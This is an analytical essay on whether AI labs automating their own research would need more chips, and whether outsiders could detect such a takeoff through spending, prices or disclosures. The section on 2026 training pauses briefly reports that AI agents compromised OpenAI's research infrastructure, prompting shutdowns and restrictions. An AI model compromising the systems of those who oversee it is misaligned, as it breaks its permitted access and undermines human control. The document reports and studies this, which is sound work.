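Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson collect several such estimates, mostly from the research group Epoch AI. The central values are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. They consider the image recognition estimate the most relevant of the four, and its plausible range is 0.8 to 2.4. Tadepalli cites a later estimate of 1.89 for language models.

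Eth and Davidson then adjust for gains that these estimates leave out, such as better scaffolding and new capabilities, and get a range of roughly 1 to 4. When they hold hardware fixed, they lower the range to between 0.5 and 2. The lower range is the relevant one here, and it extends well below 1.

They cut it partly because researchers with fixed compute could run fewer experiments, which is a possible bottleneck. They also cut it because labs may have found so many good ideas as a result of getting more chips. Each increase in scale gave researchers new, easy improvements that nobody had needed to look for before.

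*What if automating AI R&amp;D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of the transformer, the neural network design behind current language models. It performs much better than older designs at high training compute but only slightly better at low compute. A lab whose compute stopped growing would gain less from such ideas, so the historical estimates of r would be too high for it.

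This correction could be very large. Tadepalli reports a study in which Gundlach and colleagues retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the results to frontier scale. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations whose benefit depended on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of 2.6.

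In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case, where capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of training compute and algorithmic quality. Suppose a lab has 100 units of training compute. Raising algorithmic quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the lab buys more compute. In that case, progress could not continue for long without more spending.

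They reply that labs may have found algorithms that suit large scale because the labs were planning to grow and had little reason to look for others. A lab with fixed compute, or an AI system told to improve itself on fixed compute, might look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. This is plausible, but we can't judge from past frontier research how well it would work, because frontier labs were not trying to do it.

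Training time could also slow the loop. The largest models take months to train, and a lab can't use a new generation of automated researchers until that training is done. Eth and Davidson answer that labs could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. With a 30-fold gain, for example, a lab could train a model with ten times the effective compute in a third of the time. They conclude that retraining would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it, though they consider the matter open.

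### Two conditions that both have to hold

Tadepalli objects to summarising research with a single number. In the usual model, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. That would mean some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same doubt applies to millions of copies of a mediocre AI system.

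He therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research AI produces on those tasks per unit of inference compute. Doing a task better also counts as efficiency in his model, because he treats higher quality and lower compute use as interchangeable within a task.

A software intelligence explosion needs AI's efficiency and capability to both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck on the tasks AI can't do. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how far tasks can substitute for each other, AI that could do half of all research tasks would raise research output at most sixfold, however cheap it became. If only capability improves, the lab spreads the same chips over more tasks without adding automated researchers.

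Each condition has its own version of r, which must exceed 1:

```
Efficiency:   r_E = g_ν / g_R                        = 0.92 / 0.86  = 1.07
Capability:   r_C = (k · s · g_h) / [(1 − σ) · g_R]                 = 3.45
```

The growth rates are annual and logarithmic, so a g_ν of 0.92 means efficiency rises about 2.5-fold a year. The denominator, g_R, is the growth rate of research effort, which Tadepalli measures by staff numbers at frontier labs.

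For capability, he uses the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, which gives a growth rate (g_h) of 1.93. He attributes 46 percent of that growth (s) to software. The parameter k describes how work is spread across long and short tasks. He sets it at 1.31, which implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that only humans could do before. The elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.61.

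The capability estimate, r_C, could be somewhat too high and still leave the true value above 1. Tadepalli fits k to only 15 tasks longer than four hours, and including tasks longer than one hour lowers k to 0.52. That alone would reduce r_C to about 1.4. Assuming instead that tasks cannot substitute for each other at all has a similar effect. Making both changes would push r_C below 1, to about 0.5.

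The efficiency estimate has almost no margin for error. It is a weighted average of four sources, and Tadepalli gives half the weight to the fall in the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score on a science test. On its own, that source gives an r_E of about 1.4. A sixth of the weight goes to the part of progress that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale, which gives about 0.1, although it measures efficiency in training rather than in running models. If only scale-independent progress would continue on fixed chips, the efficiency condition fails badly.

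The estimate also depends on what counts as research effort. If it includes growth in experimental compute as well as staff, the denominator, g_R, rises to about 1.15 and r_E falls to 0.8.

Tadepalli also drew 200,000 sets of inputs from ranges meant to span the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49 percent of them. In 37 percent, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. He says the 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges he chose and on noisy data from past AI development. Efficiency had the lower of the two returns in 80 percent of draws, so the finding that it is the tighter constraint is more robust.

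This suggests that the rate of efficiency progress is a better indicator for outsiders than spending. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the true rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome. Both conditions held in none of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth, but in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. Capital spending provides no information about this rate. Prices for a fixed level of AI performance provide some, but they have fallen between ninefold and 900-fold a year depending on the test, partly because of cheaper hardware and pricing changes.

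Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute. It also assumes that some tasks will always require humans, so it can't describe fully automated research. And it excludes an explosion that depends on AI choosing research directions better than any person could.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate from a short calculation that each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index now raises research productivity by 9 percent, compared with the 15 percent the software loop needs.

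They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which implies that 1 percent more effort eventually gives 1 percent more efficiency. They use the relationship between training compute and test results to estimate that 1 percent more efficiency adds 0.065 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, that 0.065-point gain must raise research effort by 1 percent, or about 15 percent per point.

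The 9 percent comes from comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain in productivity, which over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded.

The fourfold figure is self-reported and very likely too high. Even if it were accurate for engineering work, it would overstate the gain for research as a whole, which also depends on experiments. For both reasons, the 9 percent figure overstates the strength of the loop.

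Other weaknesses in the calculation point the opposite way. An average over 16 points hides any recent change, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect has been growing. If the first eight points had raised productivity by 1 percent each, the last eight must have raised it by almost 18 percent each, which is above the threshold. The threshold also depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. They cite one estimate that efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, counting every stage of development. If we put that into their formula and change nothing else, the threshold falls to about 7 percent per point, and the 9 percent average would exceed it.

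They also suggest a way to estimate the strength of the loop without asking engineers, which is to multiply the share of research spending that goes on running automated researchers by a factor for how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the same one. Older studies put the factor at roughly 0.15 to 0.3. For the loop to sustain itself, automated researchers would have to account for about half of all research spending if the factor is 0.3, and all of it if the factor is 0.15. They think the share is still low, though no lab publishes it.

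A direct test by METR gives a reason for caution. It measured how much AI agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, as spending on the agents increased. The agents quickly found cheap improvements, then made almost no further progress after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent of speedup, but their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run on one narrow task. If the pattern is general, though, a lab could use all its chips to run automated researchers and soon run out of things they can discover.

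These results don't necessarily contradict Tadepalli's. He calculates how strong the loop would become as AI took over more of the research, assuming recent trends continue. Cunningham and colleagues estimate its strength while people still do much of the work. The loop could be too weak today and strong enough in two years, even with no additional chips.

### Better at research, but no more useful to customers

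According to the scarcity argument, even if the software loop did become strong enough, customers would still pay for better AI and so raise demand for new chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which they would not.

They distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI find better algorithms, from broad capabilities, which make it useful in the wider economy. The software loop depends only on narrow capabilities. AI might become superhuman at shortening training runs, where a computer can check each result immediately, but improve slowly at managing a project or handling an unusual legal dispute. The data needed to learn those broader skills could be scarce, and better algorithms would not necessarily supply it.

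The lab's research would then accelerate while its revenue stayed on trend. Its customers would not send cloud companies a surge of orders or push up rental prices. Of the versions of a takeoff considered so far, this one would affect spending least through ordinary demand.

However, Cunningham and colleagues say that dividing accelerations cleanly into narrow and broad is a strong simplification. They expect a narrow acceleration to extend to other work that is easy to check, including much of mathematics and software development. Software development is already a large market, and coding agents were one of the main causes of the rise in chip rental prices in early 2026. An AI system that made rapid progress in programming would almost certainly earn its developer more money. Revenue would stay flat only if the gains were confined to something much more specialised, such as training methods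 that did not improve the finished product.

Such specialised gains are also more likely to run out. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one. Making that process a hundred times more efficient would cut the total from 100 units to 50.5, which almost doubles overall efficiency. Further improvements to the same process could save at most another 0.5 units. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of short-lived acceleration a growth spurt. A narrower acceleration would show up less in revenue, but it would probably also stall sooner.

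### Why a lab would still want more chips

The main objection to the decoupling view is that a lab that could accelerate on fixed chips would still benefit from more chips. In the worked example, doubling the chips would double the number of automated researchers and make progress about 1.5 times as fast from the first day. Ten doublings would take 20 months instead of 30 when r is 1.2, or 12 months instead of 19 when r is 2. A lab racing its rivals would pay a great deal to save that time.

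Cunningham and colleagues make the same point more generally. If self-sustaining progress were possible, the returns to buying compute and data would probably be high, and investment would increase. So even if the decoupling argument is right, labs might still choose to spend more.

That choice would depend partly on how soon the chips could arrive. Tadepalli holds compute fixed because he thinks it is unlikely to become part of the feedback loop over the short periods that worry people. In the example where r is 2, doubling the lab's chips at the start saves more than six months, but doubling them after a year saves only about two months. In a faster takeoff, a lab would gain less from ordering chips that take a year to deliver and more from finding extra compute among existing machines.

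## The case that labs would shift compute internally and outsiders would not see it

The quickest way for a lab to add automated researchers is to run them on chips it already uses for something else. An AI system that does research runs the same way as one that answers customers. In both cases, the lab loads the finished model onto a group of chips and sends it work. To add researchers, the lab can stop another job and load the model onto those chips, without waiting for new machines or signing a contract.

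On this view, unlike the decoupling view, research uses far more compute as it accelerates. But the lab shifts that compute from its other uses, so its spending on rented compute, its purchase commitments and the capital spending of the companies it rents from stay as planned.

### A hundredfold increase without a purchase

Suppose a lab has one million chips and uses 600,000 of them for research. At first, its automated researchers run on 0.5 percent of the research chips. The lab then raises that share to 50 percent.

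| Use | Chips before | Chips after |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Automated researchers | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| Experiments, training and other research | 597,000 | 300,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The automated workforce grows 100-fold while the lab's total compute stays the same. If the lab's stock of chips tripled each year, as Patel estimates, it would take more than four years to grow 100-fold.

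The effect on research would be smaller. If twice as many researchers make discoveries only about 1.5 times as fast, 100 times as many make them about 16 times as fast. This estimate excludes the loss of half the chips for experiments and training, which could cancel much of the gain.

A lab can also do this only once. If it then gave its automated researchers every remaining chip, including those that serve customers, they would have only 3.3 times as much compute as before. Reallocation could start a takeoff or sustain one for some months, but further growth would need better software or more chips.

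### What is known about compute budgets

How realistic the example is depends on how labs divide their compute, which they rarely publish. In October 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 compute spending from press reports about documents shown to investors. OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on running finished models. It also recorded $1 billion for research compute, but it was spreading that cost over several years. Josh You assumed two years, which makes the full 2024 research cost $2 billion and the total for research and training $5 billion.

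Only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs behind released models. You's estimate is based on the likely size and length of each run. For GPT-4.5, for example, he assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low ends of these ranges give $130 million, and the high ends give $1.2 billion. The uncertainty is large, but even the higher figure is less than a quarter of the $5 billion. The investor documents dated from September 2024, so they included a forecast for the last months of the year.

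Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the analysis for two Chinese developers that had disclosed their research compute before selling shares. Final training runs took 22.6 percent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent less than a twentieth of what OpenAI did, so the low share for final runs doesn't seem to depend on size, though three companies are a small sample.

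A lab that wanted to reallocate chips to automated researchers could get few of them from its final training runs. Most would have to come from experiments and other exploratory work.

More recent figures show how labs split compute between customers and research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between customers and research in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates Anthropic's split from the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before a planned sale of shares.

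| Lab and period | Compute bill | Paying customers | Research, training and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | about 26% | about 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | roughly $17 billion | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.33 billion | at most 44% | at least 51% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | at most 27% | at least 66% |

The 600,000 research chips in the example are therefore within the normal range. The table also shows large shifts in an ordinary year, with OpenAI's research share falling by about 25 percentage points and Anthropic's rising by about 15. So an outsider who saw a lab's research share jump by 15 points could not conclude that a takeoff had begun.

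### OpenAI's hundredfold figure

At least one lab has already moved a larger share of its research compute to automated work. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), a product announcement from 9 July, states that the share of research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Internal coding inference means running AI systems that write and test code for OpenAI's own staff. A 100-fold rise means the share was at most 1 percent at the start of that period.

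OpenAI didn't publish either share. The statement is consistent with a rise from 0.01 to 1 percent or from 0.5 to 50 percent, which would have very different consequences for research. The absolute increase was probably more than 100-fold, because OpenAI's total compute was also growing. If its research compute grew at the same rate as its electrical capacity, which has recently tripled each year, the increase was about 170-fold.

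The same announcement gives a much smaller increase, about 22-fold, for the tokens that agents processed across the company. Part of the gap may come from differences between departments. OpenAI reported in a separate post that median use of Codex, its coding agent, was 56 times higher among researchers and 13 times higher in the legal department in June 2026 than in November 2025. Newer models may also need more compute per token.

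We can make a rough guess at the agents' current share of the research budget from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). By mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the 90th percentile was above $7,000. An average of about $4,000 would be consistent with both numbers. OpenAI doesn't give the organisation's size, but if it has 2,000 people, they would use about $8 million a day. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion. If half of that goes to research, as in 2025, the research budget is about $68 million a day and the agents' share is about 12 percent. The true share would be lower if customer prices include a large profit.

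This guess could easily be wrong by a factor of three. But if it is roughly right, OpenAI could increase the share only about eightfold more before it took up all research compute, so most of the hundredfold jump available from reallocation may already have happened.

By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human research labor, up from less than one before June. As far as anyone can tell, this increase did not come with a self-sustaining acceleration. OpenAI had cautioned in July that such figures do not measure research progress on their own. People had also stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A large increase in automated researchers is therefore weak evidence of a takeoff, even for someone who can count them.

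### Where the chips would come from

A lab would presumably start with its underused chips. Denain and Wu point out that research hardware often sits idle while staff fix errors, restart failed jobs or prepare the next run. Automated researchers could use some of that idle time, and might shorten it by fixing the errors themselves. Nobody outside the labs knows how much compute this would free.

Labs have less room to take compute from customers. According to a May 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Anthropic's prospectus describes customer demand as consistently greater than its available compute. Cutting off free users, an obvious low-value group, would free up little compute, since by Tom's Hardware's estimate they accounted for at most $640 million, or 7 percent, of Anthropic's compute bill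 in the first half of 2026.

After that, the lab has to choose between experiments and paying customers. Anthropic earned $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, or almost $7 in revenue for each dollar spent on serving. If it wanted another $1 billion of compute for automated researchers over six months, it could take 17 percent of the compute it used for research, training and internal work without immediately losing revenue. It could instead take 42 percent of what it spent on serving customers and lose up to $6.8 billion in revenue. The actual loss would be smaller, since it would drop the least valuable customers first, but taking the compute from experiments would still cost less in the short run.

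They are also the source that outsiders can't observe. If a lab cancels half its experiments, its customers notice nothing until the next model is late or disappointing. Even then, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the cause was a shortage of experimental compute, a research failure or a safety delay.

### What customers would notice

One way a lab could soften the effect of taking compute from customers is to keep the savings from better software. If an improvement cut the compute needed for each customer request by 40 percent, the lab in the example could serve the same customers with 240,000 chips and move the other 160,000 to research. Revenue, prices and service would stay the same. Competition makes this harder, because rivals might use similar savings to cut prices. Anthropic evidently passed on part of its savings when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. It said the cost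 per task was about 40 percent lower than for Opus 5, due to both greater efficiency and a lower price.

A lab could also free up chips for internal use by raising prices. If it charged 25 percent more and customers used 20 percent less, revenue would stay the same and a fifth of the serving chips would become available. Investors would see nothing unusual in the accounts. But customers would see the higher price at once, and labs usually publish their price lists.

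Outsiders would also see tighter usage limits and slower service, but these can have ordinary causes. In April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that rapid growth had made its service less reliable for free and subscription users at peak hours. A lab secretly moving chips to research could produce the same complaints.

Revenue is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic took in $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and a reported $16.8 billion in the third. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* calls the reason for the slowdown in growth the biggest open question about the company's finances, and suggests that demand may be nearing saturation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, mainly blames a period when rivals' models were more attractive. Moving compute from customers to research would also slow revenue growth. The published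 figures give no sign that Anthropic did this, but they can't rule it out.

A lab might accept such losses. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as putting recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI, at the core of its business plan. He calculates that the company has $131 billion on hand, about eight times its third-quarter revenue. A company with that plan and that much cash could risk disappointing customers for a few months. That would be harder while it was trying to sell shares at a price that assumed rapid growth.

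The lab could instead replace the missing capacity from outside, which would make the shift visible. Anthropic, for example, buys short-term compute when customer demand exceeds its contracted capacity, and this usually costs more per unit. If a lab moved 100,000 chips to research and rented another 100,000 for its customers, demand in the rental market would rise as much as if it had rented them for research. The shift therefore stays hidden only if customers go without or need less compute. Once a lab has used up its slack and its software savings, and cut the experiments it can do without, it has to shrink its business or get more compute from outside.

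### Shifts between companies and within them

How well a lab could hide a shift also depends on who controls the chips. SpaceX owns an AI lab and large data centers, and it both uses its compute and rents it out. In a prospectus passage quoted by Willison (2026), it describes contracts under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Either company can end them with 90 days' notice. If SpaceX wanted those chips for its own automated researchers, it would have to cancel a contract that both companies have described to investors. Anthropic would then need to replace a large part of its compute, probably in the same market as everyone else.

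Google can move chips from other work to DeepMind without any such contract. Epoch AI's central estimate for DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 is the equivalent of 1.58 million H100s, with a 90 percent range of 1.0 to 2.5 million. The range is wide because Epoch doesn't know how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and other AI products. DeepMind's compute could more than double and still be within that range. Among the largest developers, Google and Meta could probably hide a reallocation best, since they have the most other work to take chips from.

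When labs rent compute on long contracts, their spending does not reveal whether they have shifted that compute to internal use. Anthropic told investors that it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and that its supply did not rise and fall with demand during a quarter. It owes minimum payments to Google and Amazon whether or not it uses the chips. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, also reports that the company plans to set up its own data centers. Some of its future spending could then appear as its own capex, but that would not show how it used the chips either.

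### The training pauses as a test in reverse

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their training over safety concerns. If spending or rental prices responded quickly to changes in how labs use chips, the pauses might have lowered them.

According to OpenAI's September report, the best account of what happened to the chips, the company shut down a training system on 20 July after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later restored the system with tighter restrictions. Compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, fell sharply, and OpenAI paused this training for two weeks for its newest models intended for release. OpenAI does not say what it did with the unused chips during those weeks.

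A second round of restrictions on 7 August applied only to Astra, OpenAI's newest class of model. Over the following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by another 59.2 percent, while computing power for other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the decline. These percentages imply that Astra had about a quarter of the chips in the workloads OpenAI analysed, so out of every 100 chips, Astra lost about 15, other models gained about 13, and the total fell by only about 2.

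This is good evidence that a lab can move a substantial share of its research chips within a week. OpenAI concluded that compute under new controls "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses". But the chips stayed in the same kind of work. Moving them from training to inference, or from customers to research, might take longer.

Investment plans showed no visible response. Alphabet left its 2026 capex forecast unchanged in October, according to The Business Times. Microsoft cut its forecast but attributed the cut to late deliveries. Anthropic signed about $245 billion of new minimum commitments between the end of June and its October filing, a period that includes its own pause.

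Rental prices are harder to interpret. Ornn's B200 price fell 13 percent between 20 July and 17 August, almost exactly the weeks of OpenAI's first restrictions. The timing may be a coincidence. The H200 was no cheaper at the end of that period, and OpenAI rents most of its compute under long contracts, so chips it stops using don't automatically return to the spot market. One price index isn't enough to tell whether the restrictions contributed to the fall.

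Capex might still respond to a takeoff even though it didn't respond to the pauses. The pauses were partial and temporary, and a lab that expects to resume training in a few weeks has no reason to cancel a data center. Other buyers were also expanding. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter at about 2.5-fold a year, or 8 percent a month. Growth that fast could easily hide a brief drop in one lab's demand.

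A pause is also an imperfect test of a takeoff because it frees chips, which a lab can always give to another project. A takeoff would leave the lab short of chips, and it could meet the shortage internally only until it had taken all the chips from its other projects. The pauses are therefore a reasonable guide to the first weeks of a reallocation, but not to a takeoff long enough to exhaust that supply.

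### The few public windows

The $7.66 billion loss on "Alphabet-level activities" in Alphabet's quarterly accounts, which the company attributes mainly to AI research, might reflect a change in how Alphabet uses its chips. If Alphabet charges the cost of research chips to this line, moving chips from cloud customers to DeepMind would increase the loss even if capex stayed the same. If chips accounted for half the loss, doubling the number of research chips would add about $3.8 billion a quarter, which analysts would notice.

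They would not know the cause, though, since higher salaries, newly installed machines or a large training run could have the same effect.

Anthropic will probably have to publish similar figures regularly once its shares trade. OpenAI has postponed its own listing until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Such accounts separate the cost of serving customers from the cost of research, so they could reveal that a lab was diverting compute from its customers. But Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how much goes to training and how much to research.

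In the example of the million chips, customers have 400,000 chips both before and after the shift, so the accounts would show the same split even though the automated workforce had grown 100-fold. Outsiders would learn of it only if the lab chose to tell them, as OpenAI did in July.

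## Whether automated research needs more chips for experiments

In the example of the million chips, the lab ended up with 100 times as many automated researchers but only half as many chips for experiments and training. Whether its research speeds up depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments. If AI systems can work out in advance which ideas are worth trying, the lab can speed up its research with the chips it has. If every idea has to be tested, most of the new researchers will wait for compute, and the lab will need more chips to keep accelerating.

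The three views of a takeoff first disagree on whether automated research needs more chips for experiments. The decoupling view holds only if labor can replace experiments fairly well, at least for a year or two. If it can't, even a takeoff that starts in software will soon need more hardware.

### How labor and compute combine

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labor, a lab that minimizes its costs will use σ percent more compute per researcher. When σ is below 1, labor and compute are complements, and a shortage of one limits a lab's output even if it has plenty of the other. They are substitutes when σ is above 1, so a lab with enough of one can manage with little of the other.

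The standard formula is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

```
F = [ γ · E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

If σ = 1:   F = E^γ · L^(1−γ)
```

F is research output, E is experimental compute, L is research labor (human or AI), and γ is the weight on compute. Suppose the weights are equal and the lab starts with one unit of each input. At σ = 0.5, the formula simplifies to 2EL/(E + L). If labor rises to ten units while compute stays at one, output is 20/11, or about 1.8, and no amount of labor can raise it above 2. At σ = 2, adding labor can raise output without limit, even with compute fixed.

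The table shows what happens as labor grows while compute stays at one unit. The marginal product of compute is the extra research produced by adding a little more compute.

| σ | Output, labor ×10 | Output, labor ×100 | Marginal product of compute, labor ×10 | Marginal product of compute, labor ×100 | Gain from doubling compute, labor ×100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8× | 2.0× | 3.3× | 3.9× | 98% |
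| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | 3.2× | 10× | 41% |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3× | 30× | 2.1× | 5.5× | 8% |

Compute becomes more valuable in every row. With ten times the labor, its value rises more if compute and labor are complements (3.3-fold) than if they are substitutes (2.1-fold). With 100 times the labor, the order reverses, because a lab with substitutes is producing 15 times as much research and a little more compute helps a much larger operation. An outsider therefore can't tell which case applies from a rise in compute's value.

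The last column matters more for the timing of purchases. At σ = 0.5, a lab that already has 100 times the labor would gain less than 1 percent in output from another tenfold increase in labor, while doubling its experimental compute would nearly double its output. To keep growing, it has to get more chips, first by diverting those that serve its customers and then by acquiring them from outside. At σ = 2, another tenfold increase in labor would raise the lab's output almost ninefold, while doubling experimental compute would add only 8 percent, so the lab can accelerate first and buy chips later.

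By the same formula, if the lab that shifted its chips had 100 times the labor and half the experimental compute, its output would rise about 29-fold at σ = 2 but not at all at σ = 0.5.

### What past hiring and spending suggest

Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. For each of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they estimated staff numbers, wages, the rental price of compute and the amount of compute the company used for research and for training.

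Their method assumes that labs choose the cheapest mix of people and compute for the research they want to do. The response of that mix to changing prices then reveals σ. They estimated it in two ways:

```
Baseline:               ln(E/H) = constant + σ · ln(w/c)
Frontier experiments:   ln(E/H) = constant + σ · ln(w/c) + (1−σ) · ln(T)
```

H is the number of human staff, w their wage, c the price of compute and T the compute used for training. The baseline assumes that every unit of research compute is equally useful. The frontier version assumes that experiments must grow with the largest models to stay useful, so it measures research compute by the number of near-frontier training runs it could support.

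The baseline estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, is 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. The frontier version's estimate is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value near zero would make labor and compute almost perfect complements, so a million automated researchers would add almost nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

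These opposite results come from the same history. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and labs bought so much more of it that its share of their costs rose, as we would expect if compute can replace labor. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that a single near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Labs still spent a growing share of their budgets on these experiments, as they would if they couldn't do without them.

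Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different samples and measures:

| Version | Baseline σ | Frontier-experiment σ |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards (16 observations) | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only (11 observations) | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Local wages used to correct for outside influences on lab wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

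They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. That is true of the frontier version, but the last baseline estimate is below 1, which falls in the range for complements.

The estimate of σ should be lower if the price of compute is measured per experiment rather than by chip rental. Better software lets the same chips run more experiments of a given kind, so the cost of an experiment has fallen faster than the rental price of a chip. If labs were responding to a larger fall in cost than the baseline assumes, the same response implies a smaller σ.

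However, compute is only a weak bottleneck if σ is just below 1. With equal weights, the formula allows research on fixed compute to become at most about 300 times as fast when σ is 0.89, and twice as fast when it is 0.5. If compute has two-thirds of the weight, the limit at 0.89 falls to about 30 times, which would still allow a dramatic acceleration.

The frontier version has a more serious data problem. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at one-third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI's 2024 spending. As a result, the number of near-frontier experiments in their data never changes. They acknowledge that this assumption could make the frontier estimate "badly wrong". It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which must explain some of the frontier version's very close fit.

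The one-third ratio is doubtful. In Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending, research compute is closer to nine times the final training runs than to a third of them. The error would not matter if it stayed the same over the years, but nobody outside the labs knows whether it did.

Choosing between the versions is difficult. The baseline uses better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the estimate of σ. In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called these findings inconclusive.

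### How much turns on an elasticity of exactly 1

In theory, the condition for explosive growth changes sharply at σ = 1. Whitfill and Wu show that when σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, growth can explode only if ideas become easier to find as the field advances. In that case, human researchers could set off an explosion without any automation, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. When σ is above 1, the condition no longer depends on compute and is the familiar requirement that r, the returns to software research, exceed 1.

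If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor is exactly 1, fixed compute weakens the loop but does not necessarily stop it. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that labs spend about two-thirds of their research money on compute and one-third on people. If labs divide that money efficiently, compute has a weight of two-thirds in the formula, so holding it fixed cuts r to a third of its value. The estimate of 1.89 for language models becomes 0.63, which is too low to sustain an explosion. An explosion would require an initial r above 3.

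These conditions describe the long run, as labor grows without limit, but outsiders watching for a takeoff care about the first year or two. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Davidson calculates the maximum speed-up in research for different values of σ, with equal weights and fixed compute. Sceptics at Epoch AI had used a σ of 0.7, estimated from American manufacturing, which would let research become at most six times as fast. At 0.83 the maximum is 32 times, and at 0.91 it is about 1,000 times.

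Davidson thinks a limit below ten times is implausible, because enough skilled labor could design better experiments, stop failing experiments early and optimize every part of the training process. He thinks σ is most likely between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, he expects compute to make little difference until research labor has grown about 100,000-fold.

That may be too optimistic. With a thousandfold increase in labor, the formula gives a 10-fold speedup at σ = 0.83 and a 32-fold speedup at σ = 1, so at the lower value the lab has already lost two-thirds of the possible gain to limited compute. Still, a tenfold speedup on the same chips would be a takeoff by any ordinary standard, and it could occur before the lab had to buy anything.

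He also gives reasons not to rely on estimates from other industries. These estimates usually come from cases where the ratio of labor to capital changed by about a factor of two, while automation could change it by a factor of many thousands. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers gave a median estimate that research would go six times faster if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best. If intelligence helps that much, the number of researchers is a poor measure of labor.

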